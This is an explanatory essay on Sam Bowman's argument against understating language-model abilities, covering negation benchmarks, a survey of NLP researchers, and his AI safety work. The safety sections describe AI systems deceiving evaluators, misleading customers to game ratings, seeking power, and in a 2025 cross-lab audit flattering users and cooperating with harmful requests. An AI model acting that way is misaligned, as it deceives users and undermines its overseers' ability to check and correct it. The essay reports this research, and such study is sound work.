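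They then joined two colleagues to test both in *ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023). *ScoNe* starts with pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The cowboy fell off a horse" does not entail that he fell off a racehorse. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses this, because a cowboy who did not fall off a horse cannot have fallen off a racehorse. But the reversal happens only if the horse is in the negative's scope, the part of the sentence the negative applies to. If the cowboy "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the horse is outside the scope of "not", so the inference does not change. Two negatives that both apply to the horse cancel out.

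She and colleagues wrote 1,202 sets of six such pairs, varying the number and position of negatives. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on these sets using six styles of prompt, each with and without worked examples. They also tested DeBERTa after fine-tuning it on general inference data, and again after adding training data built like the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For text-davinci-003, it shows results from the best prompt, which included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also shows how a hypothetical system that ignores negatives would score.

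| Negatives in the sentences | Ignoring negation | text-davinci-003 | DeBERTa, general data | DeBERTa, added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 82 | 100 |
| One, outside the inference | 100 | 97 | 86 | 100 |
| Two, both outside | 100 | 98 | 82 | 100 |
| Two, both affecting it | 100 | 89 | 91 | 100 |
| One, affecting it | 0 | 69 | 5 | 100 |
| Two, only one affecting it | 0 | 43 | 5 | 100 |

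Most of text-davinci-003's overall score of 82% comes from questions that a system can answer correctly while ignoring negation. On the last two rows, where exactly one negative changes the answer, the model scored 69% and 43%, while guessing would give 50%. (The paper's text gives 48% for the last row, but 43% fits the overall average.) With other prompts, the overall score fell to as low as 50%.

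Evidence for Bowman's side of the dispute comes from She and colleagues, who wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories. In one set, Glen learns that his new high school requires a calculus course. The three stories differ in whether he is a fan of learning maths, is not a fan, or "isn't just a fan" but obsessive about it, and a sensible ending has to fit that detail. The model's endings made sense 92% of the time without examples and 95% with them.

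Potts concluded that both men had been right. The scores support that, though the comparison is imperfect. Each inference question has one correct answer, while many endings can suit a story. The researchers, who included both parties to the dispute, also marked the endings themselves and left out the few on which they disagreed. The model used negation correctly in most of the stories, so the general claim that "language models cannot handle negation" was false. But it was also unsafe to assume that the skill would carry over to a formal question. DeBERTa's perfect scores show that a neural network could learn the formal task too, at least from examples built to the same patterns.

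In legal work, Potts said, a model that could not deduce the consequences of a contract's clauses was "a disastrously bad reasoner", however well it continued stories. Bowman thought the puzzle was how much of a task lay within a model's "comfort zone" and how to enlarge that zone.

Later models do much better on some formal tests. The 2025 paper *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested reasoning from rules of thumb that have exceptions. Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, although versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the patterns when given no examples.

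*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) set a task closer to what Potts had wanted. It used sets of rules containing circular negatives, such as "A holds if B does not" together with "B holds if A does not". This pair has two consistent readings, one with A true and one with B true. The prompt tells the model which convention to follow in deciding whether A holds. The answer is yes if A need only be true in some consistent reading, no if it must be true in all of them, and undetermined under another convention. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on the main set of 120 rule systems, under all four conventions tested. Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, and reordering the rules changed their answers in more than half of cases. Because the rules were artificial and of a fixed complexity, the perfect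 scores do not establish that either model can be trusted with a real contract.

Claude Sonnet 5 did far worse on questions that look much simpler. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" When Claude Sonnet 5 had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version about 40% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time, and the rate across all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%.

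The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" is odd because almost any city would be a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clarity, but they told the screening model not to reject a question just for being unusual. A model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a mistake. Their own explanation, based on the inner workings of four open models, is that a negative lowers the model's preference for the original answer, but sometimes not by enough when the model was confident to begin with. Under either explanation, the result concerns odd questions and does not invalidate the perfect scores on explicit rules.

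Bowman's reporting rule would help readers of this literature. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) partly follows it when describing a 2023 study in which larger models were more likely to overlook negation. The paper names the models (GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT) and adds that instruction training reduced the problem.

Tan and Blanco (2026) are less careful in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. They open by calling negation a "longstanding challenge" for large language models, and cite a 2023 paper to support a statement about "state-of-the-art models". The largest model they tested has 3 billion parameters. They give the model sizes in the paper, but refer only to "LLMs" in the abstract.

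Tan and Blanco's experiments are informative about small models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 53% on the ScoNe inference questions, barely above guessing, and 64% after extra training in which it predicted whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. Tan and Blanco compared the improved score with 64% for text-davinci-003. But Jingyuan She and colleagues had obtained 73% from that model with a better prompt, and 82% when they added worked examples.

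## Bowman's work on AI safety, 2021–2026

Bowman wrote "The Dangers of Underclaiming" because he was already worried about advanced AI, and he changed jobs after the paper. In the acknowledgements he thanks several alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, for conversations that shaped the argument. He later said his interest came partly from giving to charity. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective causes, had inspired him to give a good deal of money to charities unrelated to AI. That put him in touch with effective altruists, who talk more than most people about where technology is heading.

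### Four reasons to fear advanced AI

NLP papers rarely discussed these concerns, so Bowman gave his readers a short overview, sorted into four groups of hypotheses.

The fear of *unaccountable organisations* applies even if no AI system misbehaves. Whoever first builds highly capable AI is likely to become very rich. If the systems can also replace technical staff, the organisation's leaders would no longer depend on employees who might refuse to carry out an unpopular decision. Better persuasion tools could also protect them from outside pressure. A few companies or governments might then decide much of humanity's future without answering to anyone.

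*Alignment and robustness failures* could happen even when developers are well-meaning and well supervised. Suppose a company trains a system to raise its customers' satisfaction ratings. In familiar conditions, the ratings go up when the service improves. A more capable system might raise them faster by misleading customers, so higher ratings would no longer mean better service. Choosing a better measure would not remove the danger, because training is imprecise and the system may learn a slightly different goal from the one its developers chose.

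*Instrumentally convergent subgoals* are intermediate aims that would help with almost any final goal. Money, computing power and political influence are useful whether a system is meant to cure a disease or sell shoes, so a sufficiently capable system has a predictable reason to seek them. The usual example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts nearly all matter on Earth into them. Bowman calls it unrealistic to imagine one machine acting alone on such a trivial goal, but he accepts the underlying point.

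The last group of arguments is that the *risks will be difficult to spot*. Developers cannot read a neural network's reasoning directly, so they may not notice that a model is unsafe or foresee how it will behave in new situations. An unsafe model would also be useful immediately, and people would want to deploy it before anyone had shown it to be safe. Bowman concludes that a safe system must be nearly as cheap and easy to build as an unsafe one.

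Bowman writes that "none of these arguments is conclusive in its current form", though he knew of no successful straightforward attempt to falsify them. That was weak support at the time, because the hypotheses concern systems much more capable than any that existed and researchers had few ways to test them.

Bowman thought the concerns deserved NLP researchers' attention whether or not they proved valid. If they were valid, the field should shift its effort from building larger models to understanding, controlling and evaluating them, since even a small risk of global catastrophe "warrants a dramatic response". If they were mistaken, NLP researchers were well placed to say so. One foundation alone had put more than $200 million into research on these risks, and a correction could redirect such money and make fearful regulators less likely to stifle a useful technology. He gives no estimate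 of how likely a catastrophe is. His argument for paying attention holds up reasonably well without one, but a reader cannot tell how dramatic a response he had in mind.

### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

Bowman doubted that many NLP researchers knew these arguments or saw their relevance. In May and June 2022, he and ten co-authors surveyed researchers in the field about their opinions, and they reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contested statements and estimated what share of the field would agree.

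The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in ACL's conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) took part. Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
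| AI could plausibly bring social change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

These answers suggest that the field had at least some awareness of the subject. Respondents also guessed correctly how divided their colleagues were over AGI and catastrophe. But Bowman's impression was about awareness, and the survey measured agreement. A researcher could call AGI a priority because of its benefits without having encountered any argument about power-seeking machines. Respondents also interpreted the catastrophe statement in different ways, and some were thinking of a malfunction that set off weapons.

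The percentages also leave out everyone who did not take a side. Respondents could say they were too poorly informed to judge a statement, and Bowman was talking about those people.

The sample also may not have represented the field. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter (37%), and about three quarters followed or took part in NLP discussions there. Some 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% lived in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Michael and colleagues suspected that much of this difference came from recruiting through Twitter and personal contacts. People who followed arguments about AI online were probably more likely both to see the survey and to have an opinion on AGI. At most 190 respondents agreed that AGI should be a priority, equal to 3% of the target group. The survey therefore shows that more than a handful of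 NLP researchers were concerned about AGI, but not that a majority were, or that Bowman's impression was wrong.

The 17% figure is more directly relevant to underclaiming. Respondents expected nearly half the field to believe that scale would solve almost everything, but fewer than one in five of them believed it. If researchers played down their results to restrain colleagues who believed too much in scale, they overestimated how many such colleagues there were. The statement was extreme, though, and someone could reject it and still describe every existing model accurately.

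### The group at NYU

Bowman began a research leave in the summer of 2022 and spent it at Anthropic. Around the same time, he founded the Alignment Research Group at NYU and explained why in a post on the university's website. The post is undated, but it mentions his sabbatical and a prize contest held that year, which puts it in the second half of 2022.

Bowman's tone had become more urgent. He wrote that models had caught up with people on benchmarks at a pace that was "pretty shocking" to him and to professional forecasters. Much of the progress was also accidental. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to learn tasks from a few examples or to reason step by step, yet it turned out to be a good basis for both.

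His complaint about academics had not changed. He wrote that discussion of large language models, especially in universities, "often badly understates the pace of progress". For example, he thought ten minutes with OpenAI's public test page would refute the claim that these models cannot handle negation even in ordinary text. He blamed a reliance on older models and on models small enough to run on a university's computers, a practical limit that a rule about citations could not remove.

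He reasoned that another decade or so of similar progress could plausibly produce systems with human-like behaviour in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. A government with such systems could assign the equivalent of a censor or intelligence agent to every citizen. He expected companies to want systems that write a plan, carry it out and revise it as they learn more, because a system that could build an entire app from a specification would be valuable. Developers might then be running systems whose goals they could not properly supervise.

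He explained why ordinary testing might miss the problem. If developers reward a model for answers they judge truthful, a model that knows little about its situation will probably learn to try to tell the truth. One that understands who is judging it may instead learn to say what its developers believe, whether or not it is true. The two models would give the same answers to every question the developers could check and differ only where the developers were mistaken. Models of the time lacked this awareness, but he found that only partly reassuring because it also made the danger harder to study.

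Bowman saw two ways to respond. The world could stop all research that might lead to powerful AI, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would sacrifice much of the technology's promise. Or it could make sure that every sufficiently powerful system was built and used responsibly. He preferred the second option, though he admitted that it required working alignment methods, their adoption by every developer, and democratic control over the developers, all of which would be very hard to achieve. He chose to work on alignment methods because the open problems looked like NLP research. He estimated that only a couple of hundred people were working on AI safety, with about a thousandth of the money going into faster AI progress.

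The group began with about a dozen researchers and a list of exploratory projects:

- They would test whether people can use an unreliable AI system to supervise work that they could not check alone, for instance by having systems debate each other.
- In "sandwiching" experiments, people would have to solve a task reliably with the help of a model that knows something they don't but cannot be trusted.
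- They would train a model to be truthful on simple questions and see whether it stayed truthful on harder ones.
- They would measure how far a model's written reasoning can depart from what it actually does.

Several members had also helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Bowman told Potts that the organisers gave out some third prizes, but that no entry met the standard for first prize, which was to reveal something important that might change how people think about scale.

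Potts doubted that "alignment" named anything new. Bowman had defined it as communicating to a model what you want, rather than teaching it how the world works. On that definition, pretraining BERT is capabilities work and fine-tuning it to label sentence pairs is alignment. Potts answered that people throughout AI already did this every day, and that the word obscured the question of whose wishes the system should follow. Bowman replied that the term is most useful for future systems, which might know how to do a task and still not do it. He left the question of whose wishes to follow to governance research, though he was not sure it could be cleanly separated from alignment.

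He also told Potts that he wanted to avoid questions tied to "contingent limitations of current models" that would predictably disappear. This applies the lesson of "The Dangers of Underclaiming" to his own choice of projects.

### "Eight Things" and the years at Anthropic

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought language models to wide public attention, Bowman wrote *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), a survey for policymakers and scholars in other fields. The survey set out views he believed were fairly common among the people building the models, most of whom worked at private companies. He had joined one of those companies himself, which gave him a closer view of the newest systems but made him less detached in judging their abilities.

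Developers still usually could not predict which skills a larger model would acquire, so a company that trained one was "buying a mystery box". Developers also could not reliably steer a model's behaviour or explain its inner workings. These claims added support for the paper's warning that risks would be hard to spot.

Bowman cites "The Dangers of Underclaiming" for the point that one model's consistent failure is far from enough to show that no other model can succeed. He adds that even the same model may succeed if the request is reworded. He also treats a single good answer as weak evidence of a general skill, because the model may have memorised it or someone may have picked it out for a demonstration. This standard is more even-handed than his 2022 reporting rule, which did not cover successes.

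He also softened his position on negation. The founding post had treated models' supposed weakness in this area as easy to refute. After his argument with Potts, Bowman listed negation among the areas where models showed "what appear to be systematic weaknesses", and said there was little basis for predicting when these would go away.

One of Bowman's figures is slightly off. He says that 36% of a sample of 480 researchers found an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. Although 480 people completed the survey, the 36% is a share of only those in the 327-person target group who took a side on the question. The error doesn't affect his argument.

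In the interview with Potts, Bowman still spoke of his sabbatical as temporary, but it kept getting longer. On an older university page, he describes a leave "through at least 2025", spent mostly leading an Anthropic research group on alignment and evaluation. His current homepage calls it a long-term leave and says he led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had chosen the group for an alliance of outside safety testers, with a gift of $25,000, and still named Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, but his own account is probably the better guide to his role. According to MATS's *Sam Bowman*, a profile by a training programme for safety researchers, his group at Anthropic works on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, with a particular focus on evaluation.

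In *The Checklist*, an essay from September 2024, Bowman set out his view of what a company like Anthropic would have to get right if it built AI that could replace people in any remote job, including AI research. In *Putting up Bumpers*, from April 2025, he proposed a strategy for the first such systems. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. He argued that developers might fail to align a model at the first attempt, but could set up several largely independent ways to notice and correct the failure. These would include studying the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour before release, and monitoring the model afterwards. The plan depends on tests that give developers an accurate picture of their own models.

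He ran such tests in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI examined each other's public models. Bowman and his Anthropic colleagues looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. They judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be about as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, or better. They were more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with harmful requests. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree.

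This report does much of what Bowman had asked of others in 2022. It names the models and says that the settings were artificial and designed to bring out bad behaviour. It also credits a competitor where its models did well, rather than comparing its own system with a weakened rival. But the subject had changed from what models can do to what they tend to do. A test built to provoke misconduct can prove that a model is capable of it, but reveals little about how often it happens in ordinary use. Bowman had made the same objection to scores on adversarially collected test sets.

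### The forecasts and 2026

In "The Dangers of Underclaiming", Bowman dated his predictions only loosely, to "the coming decades" and "many years or decades". A year or so later, he thought human-like language use, reasoning and planning could plausibly arrive in "another decade or so", which points to the early 2030s. He had some reason to shorten his estimate. Organisers of a 2021 competition had paid experienced forecasters to predict language models' scores on two tasks over four years. Bowman recounts in "Eight Things" that the results after one year substantially exceeded what the forecasters had expected after three.

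Two results from 2026 suggest that even the shorter estimate may have been too cautious about reasoning, though this is less clear for work in general. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and very few people could solve any of its problems. When Epoch AI launched the level in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026.

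The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to the ability Bowman had in mind, since its tasks require planning as well as reasoning. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. The model still fell short of the professional on most projects, so by this measure Bowman's forecast has not yet come true, though only four of the roughly ten years he allowed have passed.

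Bowman's own forecasts do not count as underclaiming, because the term applies to claims about existing systems. His phrase "many years or decades" is also too vague for fast progress to prove wrong. But a reader who relied on it for planning in 2022 would have prepared too slowly, which is the harm he feared from other people's understatements.

Companies can understate progress too. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of internal data from Anthropic, Bowman's employer. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

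The report's fault concerned the speed of research, whereas the ones Bowman described in 2022 concerned the abilities of particular models. It also did not involve outdated systems or careless citation, since no one had better access to the evidence than Anthropic. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

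Outsiders could not easily have corrected the August report. An academic who doubts an old claim about BERT can run a newer model and publish the result, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before publishing the assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.
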